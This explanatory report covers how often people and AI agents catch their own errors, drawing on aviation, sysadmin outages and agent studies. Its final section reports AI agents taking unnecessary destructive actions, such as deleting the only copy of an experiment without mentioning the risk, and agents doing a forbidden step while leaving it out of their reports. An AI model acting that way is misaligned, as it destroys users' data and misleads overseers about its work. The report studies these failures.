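In the example, the pilot catches 70 of every 100 errors he makes, and his colleague catches 8 of the remaining 30, or 27 per cent. Together they catch 78 per cent.

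A crew's rate cannot be used to work out how often pilots catch their own errors. A crew rate of 55 per cent could mean that pilots catch 55 per cent of their own errors and their colleagues catch none of the rest, or that pilots catch only 10 per cent and their colleagues catch half of what remains (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55). The crew's rate sets only an upper limit, since pilots cannot catch a larger share of those errors on their own than both pilots catch together. If an administrator working alone at night also caught 10 per cent of her own errors, she would miss the other 90 per cent, even if a colleague beside her would have caught half of them.

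## How often do system administrators catch a dangerous command in time?

No study, including any from 2025 or 2026, seems to have measured how often system administrators in general catch a dangerous command in time. One experiment from 2004 comes fairly close, and several companies have published detailed accounts of single accidents.

Records of real outages, like incident reports, leave out errors that people correct in time, so they can't show how often administrators catch a dangerous command. Ten outages could come from 20 errors or from 1,000, with the rest corrected before they did harm. Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson's *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* has this limitation, though it found that operator error was the largest single cause of failures at two of three large internet services.

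### Volunteers running a test website

For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built an auction site modelled on eBay, with simulated customers. Two web servers passed requests to five application servers, which shared one database. The researchers recruited 21 volunteers to run the site: 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two members of their department's computing staff. In 27 sessions the volunteers did planned maintenance, such as adding a server or moving the database to a faster machine. In another 16 they had to find and repair a fault the researchers had introduced. The researchers recorded every command, and a display showed the volunteers how many requests the site was handling.

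The volunteers made 42 errors in the 43 sessions. (Nagaraja and colleagues call all of them mistakes, although some were slips or lapses.) Twenty-four were wrong settings and 14 were faulty restarts of a program. Nineteen of the 42 errors immediately reduced the number of requests the site could handle. Experts also made errors in a large share of their sessions, partly because they did most of the hardest tasks.

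Nagaraja and colleagues do not give the number of errors that the volunteers noticed, but their descriptions of individual errors show how 16 of them turned out:

| Outcome | Errors |
|---|---|
| The volunteer found the error | 8 |
| The site had a visible problem, but the volunteer did not find the cause | 4 |
| The volunteer never noticed | 4 |
| Not described | 26 |

The volunteers found between 8 and 34 of their 42 errors (19 to 81 per cent), depending on how many of the 26 unclear cases they noticed. Even 81 per cent is below the 96.5 per cent of errors that office workers noticed in their everyday computer work. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers recorded only commands that were run, which left out typing errors that volunteers corrected before pressing Enter.

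Three of the four errors that volunteers never noticed were the same lapse. When adding an application server, three novices entered its details in a settings file but left its name out of the last line. The new server started normally but never received a request. The other servers could handle all the traffic, so the display showed no problem. The novices could have found the error in the web server's log, but they either did not look or looked in the wrong log.

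Nagaraja and colleagues report how long the volunteers took to notice and repair seven of the errors. The times ranged from 10 to 45 minutes and averaged about 21. One error did no immediate harm because it only left a new server unused, but most of the others had already slowed or stopped the site. If harm means any loss of service, the volunteers found far more errors than they caught before they did harm.

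Wrong diagnoses took even longer to catch. In one task, the researchers made the database's disk fail intermittently and asked four experts to find the fault. One found it in 34 minutes. The other three had not found it after an average of two hours, although two of them had opened a log containing several messages about the disk. One of the three changed a setting on two working servers, which cut them off from the rest of the site. These experts acted on a wrong idea of the fault, like the control room operators who explained away each alarm, and their repairs added new errors.

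Nagaraja and colleagues then built a system for testing changes before they could affect customers. An administrator takes a server out of the live site, changes it and has the system send it copies of real requests. The system compares the replies with those of a working server. The researchers estimate that it would have caught 28 of the 42 errors, while testing on a separate copy of the site would have caught 17. The system would have missed unnecessary restarts, for example, because the server still gives the right replies afterwards.

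The system would have given the volunteers time to correct two thirds of the errors before customers noticed anything, but this is not the rate at which the volunteers caught errors themselves. Having time to correct an error was not always enough. In a later trial, the system showed one student that an upgraded web server did not work, and the student gave up after trying to fix it for 35 minutes.

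### What undo can and cannot reverse

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server on which an administrator can reverse almost any error. Suppose she sets up a spam filter wrongly at nine in the morning, and by noon it has deleted hundreds of genuine messages. Restoring a backup from before nine would erase everything that had happened since. The server avoids this by keeping its own record of every incoming message and every change that users make. The administrator rewinds the whole machine to nine o'clock, repairs the filter and replays the recorded messages and changes, so the genuine messages are delivered.

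The system can reverse a wrong setting, a faulty upgrade or damaged data, but not what people have already seen or done. If a user has read a message that the repaired filter now blocks, the system can only leave a note explaining why the message disappeared. If a sender has received a notice that a message could not be delivered, the system will not deliver the message later, because the sender may already have reacted to the notice.

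Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final failure notice when the server rejects a message, typically by four hours. The sender immediately gets a provisional notice that the server will keep trying. An administrator who has accidentally set the server to reject genuine mail has four hours from the first rejected message to fix the setting without losing any mail. She has much longer to correct errors whose effects stay inside the machine. Brown and Patterson estimate that one 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of records for 10,000 users.

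Undoing an error also takes time. Rewinding a server with 10,000 users took nearly ten minutes, and the recorded traffic replayed only about 1.3 times as fast as it had originally arrived. Replaying three hours of traffic at that level would take more than two hours, during which users could read their mail but not change anything.

Brown and Patterson measured the system's speed and storage needs but had not yet tested it with human operators. Their results show that an administrator could have weeks to notice an error, but not how many she would notice in that time.

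### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, kept its main database on a server called db1 and a standby copy on another called db2. On the evening of 31 January 2017, spam helped overload the database, and the standby fell so far behind that it stopped updating. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how engineers emptied db2 to copy the database across again, but the copying program hung. One engineer thought leftover files on db2 might be the cause and decided to delete the database directory there, but ran the command on db1 instead.

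Deleting from the wrong server was a slip, because he meant to delete the directory on db2. His reason for deleting it was a mistake, because, as another engineer later explained, the copying program normally prints nothing while it waits for the main server to start sending data. The mistake would have done no harm on db2, since the directory there was already empty.

To catch the slip, the administrator had to notice which server he was on, and the two servers' names differed by one digit. He could not have found it by rereading his command, because the same command would have been correct on db2. It was about eleven at night where he was, and he had been planning to stop work, but then the standby failed.

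GitLab's two accounts differ on how quickly the engineer noticed his mistake. The day after the accident, GitLab (2017) wrote that he noticed after a second or two. In the postmortem, GitLab wrote that he stopped the deletion a second or two after noticing, which doesn't establish how long he took to notice. Either way, only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes were left when he stopped it.

GitLab then found that most of its backups did not exist. The daily backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had rejected the automatic warnings. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the company assumed that its other backups were enough. The two usable copies had both been made for testing. One was almost 24 hours old. The other was about six hours old, and existed only because the same engineer had made it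 that afternoon for a different project.

Restoring the database from the six-hour-old copy took about 18 hours. GitLab lost the changes that users had made after the copy was taken, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

The engineer noticed his slip and reacted about as fast as anyone could, but the command had already done harm by the time he noticed. Noticing a second earlier might have saved more files, but a database missing a large part of its files would probably still have needed a backup. The failed backup program was also an error, and nobody noticed it until they needed the backup. GitLab said this was because nobody had been responsible for testing it.

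After the accident, GitLab started taking snapshots every hour, so the same slip would now destroy at most about an hour of changes. It also planned to make the command line show more clearly which server an engineer is using. It decided not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, because a safer delete command would not prevent data loss from a damaged disk or the many other possible causes.

Two years later, the University of Cambridge made a similar error on its own installation of GitLab's software. According to its *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), the university put an old backup on the live server instead of a test server. An unrelated surge in load hid the early signs, and several minutes passed before anyone noticed the loss. Staff didn't discover that they had a more recent backup until about an hour after the accident.

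### Amazon's storage outage

Four weeks after GitLab's accident, an Amazon Web Services employee typed a wrong value into a command and caused an outage of more than four hours. The employee was following an established procedure to investigate a slow billing system for S3, the company's online storage service. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command should have removed a few servers but removed many more. Two other parts of S3, including the one that tracked where every object was stored, lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart.

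The employee entered the command at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was working normally again at 1:54 p.m. Amazon had not completely restarted these parts of S3 in its larger regions for many years. The service had grown enormously since then, so the restart took longer than the company expected.

Amazon Web Services does not report when the employee noticed the error. Noticing it immediately might have shortened the outage slightly, but the restart was unavoidable once the servers were gone. Unlike GitLab's engineer, who could interrupt a deletion that was still running, the Amazon employee had nothing left to interrupt after the command took effect.

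Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly, which gives an employee time to see the first effects and stop. The tool also now blocks any removal that would leave part of the service below its minimum capacity. This limit is a constraint of the kind Sellen describes, and it works even if the employee never notices the wrong number.

### What prompts, delays and undo change

A confirmation prompt gives an administrator another chance to notice an error before the command runs, but how much it helps depends on what it shows. GitLab's engineer meant to delete an empty database directory on db2, so he would presumably have answered yes if asked whether he was sure. A prompt stating that he was about to delete 300 gigabytes from db1 might have alerted him to the mistake. But a prompt is little help with a mistake such as deleting the payroll files, because the administrator sees the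 directory name she expects.

Delayed deletion gives an administrator more time before a mistake causes harm, but it does not make her more likely to notice the mistake and may even remove a clue. The administrator in the earlier example noticed her slip because the server reported 200 gigabytes of free space instead of 20. If the server had kept the deleted files for two weeks, it might have reported no new free space.

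The delay is also more useful if the files disappear from view right away, because any program that needs them will then fail while the server still has a copy, and the failure may alert her. If the files stay in place until the two weeks are over, everything works normally until it is too late. Hiding the files helps only if a program needs them before the delay ends. If she deletes the payroll files on the first of the month and the program next reads them on the last, the server will already have deleted its copy when the program fails.

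Undo makes a correction more likely to work, and it extends the time to harm for as long as the earlier state is available. Like delayed deletion, it does nothing if the administrator never notices the error. It also can't help with a command that exposes information, such as one that publishes customers' passwords. Even after she takes the passwords offline, people who saw them may remember them or have copies. Only a check before such a command runs can prevent the harm.

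### Confirming by habit

People who have to confirm many harmless actions may start to confirm everything. Evidence for this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

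Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone does not show that they approve out of habit. Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user who read every one carefully might also approve 97 per cent.

The software blog Hyrax reports that people in a test by Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6 per cent. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

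The decline may reflect habit, but tiredness could produce the same pattern. Habit cannot explain most of the failures, because people missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have trusted the agent from the beginning.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and concludes that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That may be right, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is a less common reason to reject a single command.

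The people in the test were checking an agent's commands, so the 13.6 per cent does not measure how often administrators would catch their own errors at a prompt. That rate could be higher or lower, because people checking their own work tend to notice slips more easily than mistakes, while observers tend to notice mistakes more easily.

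## What makes people more or less likely to catch an error?

People tend to catch more of their errors when they can see the results, have attention to spare and have a reason to look again. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others. They often compare different tasks or different people, which makes it hard to isolate a single cause.

### Visible feedback

In a follow-up to Thomas and Petrilli's interviews with senior pilots, trained observers watched 40 training sessions in an airline's flight simulator. In each session, a captain and a first officer flew a series of exercises under an instructor. The observers recorded 277 errors. The pilots noticed about half of them, the instructor pointed out another 19 per cent, and all three missed the remaining 31 per cent.

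The share they missed varied widely with the type of error:

| Type of error | Number | Missed by both pilots and the instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the aircraft | 104 | 17% |
| Checklists | 20 | About 25% |
| Entries in the flight computer | 19 | 26% |
| Settings on the autopilot panel | 18 | 33% |
| Communications | 11 | 45% |
| Callouts | 26 | 77% |
| Cross-checks | 3 | 100% |

Feedback probably explains much of the gap between how often handling errors and missed callouts are caught. A pilot who banks too steeply can feel it and see it on the instruments, but nothing alerts a pilot who misses a callout. Attention may also contribute, since pilots and instructors are likely to focus more on how the aircraft is flying than on whether someone has missed a callout.

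About a third of the callout errors (9 of 26) led to an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, roughly the same share as for handling errors. Errors that give poor feedback can therefore still be important.

### Practice and experience

Practice can teach people what a normal result looks like. In the database experiment by Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola, participants noticed more of their errors as they gained experience with the task. But practice also lets people work without paying much attention, and they can then easily miss a familiar action done in the wrong place.

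Saward expected experienced naval engineers to make more errors than junior ones but to detect more of them. In a test at a Royal Navy engineering school, the supervisors did make more errors, but they later noticed only 6 per cent of them without prompting, compared with 33 per cent for the junior engineers. The supervisors also had harder tasks, such as coordinating an aircraft's maintenance records, while the junior engineers did jobs such as topping up oil. Because the tasks differed, the result doesn't show that experience makes people worse at noticing errors.

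### Workload, interruptions and time pressure

The observers in the flight simulator judged that distraction or lack of attention contributed to 53 per cent of the errors and high workload to 50 per cent. These figures describe why pilots made errors, so they don't show whether busy pilots noticed a smaller share of them. A pilot might make twice as many errors on a hectic approach as on a quiet one and still notice half of them in both cases.

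There is indirect evidence that people notice more of their errors when they have attention to spare. In Saward's diary study, naval engineers who realised they had made an error in a finished job were often working alone on an undemanding task when they did. But Saward did not record how much time they spent on each kind of work. If they spent most of the day alone on routine jobs, most of these realisations would have come then anyway. The engineers also said they were concentrating hard on the task they were doing when they realised, although Saward suspects they only meant that they were doing nothing else.

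The effect of interruptions on whether people catch their errors is even less certain. Interruptions clearly cause lapses. For example, an administrator who takes a phone call may forget to run a backup. But none of these studies measured whether interruptions also make people less likely to notice a lapse later.

Researchers have measured the effect of time pressure more directly. In the button-pressing experiments that Vidal and colleagues reviewed, the share of wrong responses that people failed to stop was up to four times as large when they aimed for speed as when they aimed for accuracy. These corrections take a fraction of a second, so this ratio may not apply to an administrator who has ten minutes instead of an hour to repair a server.

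More time doesn't always help people catch many more errors. In the simulator, the pilots or the instructor noticed 59 per cent of all errors within a minute and only another 9 per cent after that. If an administrator's errors follow a similar pattern, a longer delay before a command takes effect may help her catch few extra errors unless something makes her look at the command again.

### Checking for errors on purpose

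Most research on deliberate checking has tested people on work that somebody else produced. Panko (2007) recommends logic inspection, in which a person reads through a spreadsheet's formulas looking for errors, and considers it feasible and effective. But in eight laboratory experiments he collected, 982 participants found only 63 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in spreadsheets. He also cites experiments in which people inspecting software caught only about half of the errors.

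A check that finds 63 per cent of errors can still leave several in a long document. If people make an error in 1 to 5 per cent of formulas, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas will contain two to ten errors on average, and 0.7 to 3.7 will remain after one such inspection. The inspector may not realise that errors remain. In one of Panko's experiments, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone were overconfident about how well they had done.

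Panko treats checking one's own spreadsheet as a separate question. Someone who built a spreadsheet knows what each formula was supposed to do, which should help her find slips but not mistakes. If she wrongly thinks a tax applies to the price before a discount, she will approve a formula that calculates it that way.

When told to check their work, participants in Allwood and Montgomery's statistics experiment removed only 29 per cent of their remaining errors. But they had probably already found the easiest ones, whereas someone inspecting a spreadsheet with planted errors starts with the easy ones still in it. Including the errors they noticed while solving the problems, participants removed 34 of their 56 errors, or 61 per cent. These results give no good reason to think that people are worse at finding their own errors than other people's, although the tasks were different and 56 errors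 is a small number.

### Prompts to stop and review

People often don't review finished work unless something makes them. In his diary study, Saward found fewer deliberate reviews than he had expected from engineers in a safety-critical job. Engineers who deliberately reviewed their work found their errors almost three times as quickly as those who noticed an error without looking for one. But the study included only 51 usable cases, and a person who reviews a job soon after finishing it is bound to find errors sooner.

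Saward then tested whether prompts would help. He recruited 120 engineers taking courses at the naval engineering school, half junior engineers and half supervisors. Each did five well-practised tasks while an instructor discreetly watched for errors. Within two hours of a task, the instructor prompted the engineer to review it.

Three of the prompts were booklets of 20 cards. They showed the names of things that engineers commonly forget or get wrong, such as a filler cap or a set of keys, or pictures of them, or both. For the fourth prompt, "stop, look and listen", engineers paused, looked around or pictured the finished job, and went over in their minds what they had done. A control group got no prompt. Each group of junior engineers or supervisors had 12 members. They found these shares of their errors:

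| Prompt | Junior engineers | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 33 (33%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
| Stop, look and listen | 16 of 22 (73%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| Word cards | 10 of 22 (45%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Picture cards | 17 of 39 (44%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Cards with words and pictures | 12 of 28 (43%) | 6 of 52 (12%) |

With the prompt "stop, look and listen", the two groups together found 73 per cent of errors (37 of 51), compared with 16 per cent (14 of 86) without a prompt. They did not raise more false alarms. With this prompt, the supervisors raised none and the junior engineers raised eight, compared with ten in the junior engineers' control group.

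The word cards look less useful once false alarms are counted. Supervisors who used them found 33 per cent of their errors, far more than the control group, but they also suspected an error in 8 of the 19 cases where there was none. The cards may just have made them doubt their work. Saward suggests that supervisors read so much paperwork that they had stopped responding to written words, and that going through a booklet may have distracted them from thinking about the job.

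The difference between 73 and 16 per cent is large, but we can't tell from the test how much of it the prompt caused. Saward assigned the prompts by course, so every engineer in a group had taken the same course, and the first course always served as the control. On the same set of tasks, supervisors with word cards made 103 errors, while those told to stop, look and listen made 29. Either the courses differed in skill or the instructors differed in what they counted as an error, and both could also affect the share of errors found. The instructors knew which prompt they had given, and most didn't complete their forms.

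Even if the prompt did cause the improvement, it may have helped only by making the engineers pause. Saward acknowledges this possibility, and he had no group that took a break without a prompt. The distinction may not matter much to an employer, since a pause takes little time, but it matters more to someone designing a prompt, who wouldn't need to choose 20 cards carefully if a quiet minute worked as well.

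A review of this kind comes after the action, unlike a confirmation prompt. An engineer can go back and tighten a bolt before the aircraft flies, but an administrator who reviews a deletion an hour later can undo it only if the server still has a copy of the files.

### Asking a second person

A colleague doesn't share the belief or the wandering attention that caused the error, but usually knows less about what the person intended. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study of aircraft piloting by Doireau and others in which outside observers noticed about 30 per cent of errors. Observers were better at noticing errors if they were experts and if they were watching when the error happened. They were also better at noticing mistakes than slips, the reverse of how people usually do with their own errors. Those who noticed an error were convinced they were right, especially if they were experts.

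Blavier and colleagues don't say how many observers took part or what the observers knew about the flights, so their 30 per cent figure is a weak basis for predicting how many errors a colleague would notice in another setting. In Berman and Dismukes's study, captains caught a similar share of first officers' deviations (28 per cent), but first officers caught only 12 per cent of captains'.

People are also better placed to repair errors they notice themselves. According to Blavier and colleagues, Doireau and others found that people recovered from about 90 per cent of the errors they detected by monitoring their own actions. People often detect these errors while the action is still under way, when there is less to undo. A colleague has to notice the error, decide that it is one and then explain it, which leaves less time for repair.

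A colleague who notices an error may also decide not to mention it. In the simulator study that followed Thomas and Petrilli's interviews, instructors pointed out 31 per cent of the errors on the first day, when they were training the pilots, but only 9 per cent on the second, when they were examining them. The instructors were probably not that much less observant on the second day, but as examiners they had more reason to wait and see whether the crew would find the error.

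Adding more people helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. In the experiment in which Panko's participants were overconfident, they first inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and groups found 83 per cent. If the three members had missed errors independently, all three would have missed only about 5 per cent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups missed 17 per cent, more than three times as many.

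In their meetings, the groups only pooled errors that members had already found, and one group left out one of them. But most of the shortfall probably came from errors that were hard for everyone to spot. If one person overlooks a missing cost because nothing in the spreadsheet points to it, the next person is likely to overlook it for the same reason.

### Dependence between an error and its check

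Dependence is how likely a check is to fail because the action it checks has already failed. An administrator who types 2019 because she is thinking of the wrong year is also likely to miss the error when she rereads the command. If her finger landed on the wrong key, she is much more likely to see it.

Swain and Guttmann (1983) proposed a way to estimate this effect in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which engineers use to estimate how likely people are to make errors in running a plant. They distinguish five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At zero dependence, the check fails with its basic chance N, whether or not the action went wrong. At complete dependence, an error in the action means that the check is certain to fail. For the three levels in between, the chance that the check fails after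 an error is:

low dependence: (1 + 19N) ÷ 20

moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) ÷ 7

high dependence: (1 + N) ÷ 2

Suppose the administrator's check normally misses one error in ten, so N is 0.1. If she makes 100 errors, the formulas give these results:

| Dependence | Chance that the check fails | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 22.9 |
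| High | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 |

The formula for low dependence can be written as 1/20 + (19/20) × N. In one case out of 20, whatever caused the error also makes the check fail. In the other 19, the check fails at its usual rate, N. The shared cause makes the check fail in one case out of seven at moderate dependence and one out of two at high dependence.

A more careful check therefore can't make up for high dependence. If the administrator concentrates so hard that N falls from 0.1 to 0.01, she will still miss 50.5 errors out of 100, down from 55. If she instead reduces the dependence from high to low, with N still at 0.1, she will miss 14.5.

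By the same reasoning, a less skilled checker can catch more errors than a better one. A colleague who would normally miss 30 per cent of errors, three times as many as the administrator, would miss 33.5 per cent if the colleague's check had low dependence on her work. The administrator would miss 55 per cent if she checked her own work at high dependence. This advantage disappears if the colleague knows too little. The outside observers in the study by Doireau and others missed about 70 per cent of errors, more than the administrator would miss in her own work.

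These calculations are less exact than they look. Swain and Guttmann chose the values of one in 20, one in seven and one in two largely by judgement, because there was little data on how often one human failure follows from another. Analysts also need judgement to choose a level. Swain and Guttmann prepared the handbook for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, which has published a version with guidelines for this choice, such as considering how closely the two tasks are related. Two analysts could still reasonably disagree about whether a check has moderate or high dependence, which for N = 0.1 would change the estimated number of missed errors from 23 to 55. Later NRC guidance, for a method called SPAR-H, also makes dependence a separate step in the estimate.

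The formulas are better supported as a warning against simply multiplying failure rates. Panko's groups, in which each reader missed 37 per cent of the errors, offer a rough comparison with real data. If each reader is highly dependent on the one before, the formula gives the second and third readers a 0.685 chance of missing an error that the previous reader missed. All three would then miss 0.37 × 0.685 × 0.685, or about 17 per cent, as the groups did. The match may be a coincidence. But the three people inspected separately, so an analyst who looked only at how they worked might well have rated their dependence as low and predicted that all three would miss only 6 per cent.

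Dependence between checks is likely to be even higher when the same person does both. Berman and Dismukes report that many people find it difficult to check something carefully twice within a short time, which airline procedures often require. A pilot sets the switches from memory and then confirms them with a checklist. A busy pilot may see the second check as a waste of time and combine the two steps, answering the checklist from the memory of having set the switch. If that memory is wrong, the checklist does not catch the error.

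Berman and Dismukes recommend that airlines decide which items need a second look, tell pilots why, and remove unnecessary repetition from checklists. An administrator can also make her second look different from the first. She can list the files in the directory named 2019 and see whether they belong to the project she means to delete, instead of rereading the name in her command. Seeing the files may reveal that she has the wrong year in mind, which rereading the name would not. To catch a mistake such as deleting the payroll files, she would have to search for programs that use them or ask somebody who knows how payroll works.

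## How often do AI agents catch their own errors?

In recordings of ordinary computer tasks, AI agents corrected between 33 and 66 per cent of their errors, depending on the model and the task. Researchers know much less about how often an agent stops itself before running a destructive command.

These agents use language models, which write text, including commands, one piece at a time. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has detected an error, so researchers usually count an error as detected when the model writes that something is wrong or starts to correct it.

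### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3."

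Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and calculates it as one minus the share of errors corrected in the model's text divided by the share corrected in the user's. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's text and 20 of the same 100 in its own, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 freely available models that answer without first reasoning step by step. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, did better but still had a clear gap:

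| Planted error | Corrected in the user's text | Corrected in the model's own text | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Faulty step in a school maths problem | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Error from a real model's maths solution | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |

The blind spot was small in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and some of them corrected slightly more errors in their own text than in the user's. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which often includes examples of someone making an error and correcting it, while the data for ordinary chat models rarely does. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the 14 models' average blind spot by 89 per cent, so they must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

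Planted errors probably exaggerate how much this matters in practice. When Tsui also showed three small models errors they had made themselves, presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4 to 11 per cent of them. A model that gets a sum wrong because it doesn't know the method will probably accept the same wrong answer from someone else, just as the administrator who has forgotten about payroll would approve a colleague's plan to delete the same files.

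Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, repeated the comparison with an instruction in every version to check the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the wrong claim in 16 of 30 tasks when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and in 28 of 30 when a user message repeated it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so in 40 and 90 per cent of tasks, respectively. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 67 to 73 per cent, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rejected the claim every time in a smaller test.

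These rates are hard to generalise because Chen and colleagues used only tasks in which the model had let the error stand before anyone told it to check. Their measure is also strict. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and Chen and colleagues don't count that as a correction, though Tsui would.

Telling a model to distrust itself did not have the same effect as moving the error. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, rejected 17 per cent of the wrong claims when told to check its reasoning, but only 3 per cent when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a similar result with a model playing computer games. Five sentences of advice to check its work did not help it find a fact it had missed, but stating the fact improved its next move.

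Models don't reliably correct users either. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models corrected false claims when asked about them directly. When the same claims appeared in a routine request, such as a writing task, the models left 19 to 90 per cent of them uncorrected, depending on the model.

For an agent with command-line access, it matters more whether the model can judge an action it has just proposed. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 rated working code above faulty code in about 99 of 100 pairs. The figure fell to 89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of forwarding confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after forwarding them itself.

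Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. So developers can't assume that reasoning models judge their own risky actions fairly, even though these models do well on Tsui's planted maths errors. Moving the check to a fresh conversation should make it more independent, but the same model may still hold the false belief that led to the action.

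### Errors that agents make themselves

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They collected 1,259 recordings of agents browsing websites, editing documents and working across several applications. Two language models marked possible errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 per cent:

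| Model and task | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 33% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer uncorrected in each run. The GPT-5 recordings date from August 2025 and involve different tasks and agent software. They also contain no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some corrections. All four models were well behind the newest ones by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

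The agents visibly recognised 553 of the errors they corrected. Their detection rate was at least 39 per cent, since they may also have noticed errors that they failed to correct. They showed no sign of recognising the other 172 errors they corrected, as when an agent switches pointlessly between two product pages and then picks the right product. An agent can correct an error without detecting it, like the typists who pressed backspace and denied making an error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an older Claude model detected 10 per cent of its errors but corrected 29 per cent.

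Agents that recognised an error typically did so about one step after making it, where a step is one action and the computer's response. On desktop tasks, half of all corrections were complete within two steps, though the slowest took 78. Noticing an error one step later is soon enough to fix text typed in the wrong box, but too late to prevent an irreversible deletion.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models on longer tasks in software engineering, command-line work and science. Human annotators marked the first step in each run that was wrong given the available evidence and led away from a solution. Other models then judged whether the agent had noticed the mistake.

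Agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5 per cent of the runs that contained one. They noticed it unaided in about one run in seven, and in nearly half of the runs they noticed it only after something such as an error message revealed it. They solved the task in 30.5 per cent of these runs. This is lower than the 52 per cent in the study by Duan and colleagues, but solving a whole task is harder than correcting one error.

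Agents did not solve more tasks in the setting where they noticed their mistakes more often. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 per cent of runs but solved the task in 72 per cent, because automatic tests showed them what still failed. On the command line, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues explain that the command line gave them less feedback on whether a repair had worked.

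Agents also often fail to act on evidence of their own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68 runs contained information that contradicted the agent's error before its effects appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error, because the new plan typically kept the false belief behind the old one.

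### Destructive actions

Rahman and colleagues describe a run that closely resembles the administrator's problem. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The agent finished the project, and the run counted as a success under the automatic scoring.

Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their recordings, most of them serious destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and in 97 per cent of cases the agent did not mention any risk. But like accident reports, the audit covers only actions that agents carried out, so it cannot show what share of dangerous commands agents stop in time.

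*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes cases where an agent should stop, but they involve data analysis, not deletion. Agents had to decide whether the data justified moving to the next stage. In a sample of 60 decisions by 11 agents, they took the right course in only 17 per cent of the cases where they should have stopped. Experts who read the final reports put the figure at 50 per cent, because some agents had carried out a forbidden step but left its result out of the report. An agent can still correct a report by leaving out a result, but it cannot restore deleted files that way.

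Agents can also notice the damage afterwards if they check their work. *Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash visibly checked its work near the end of a command-line task between 24 and 37 per cent of the time on three sets of tasks, and 66 per cent of the time on a fourth. These figures count all checks, including those that found nothing wrong.

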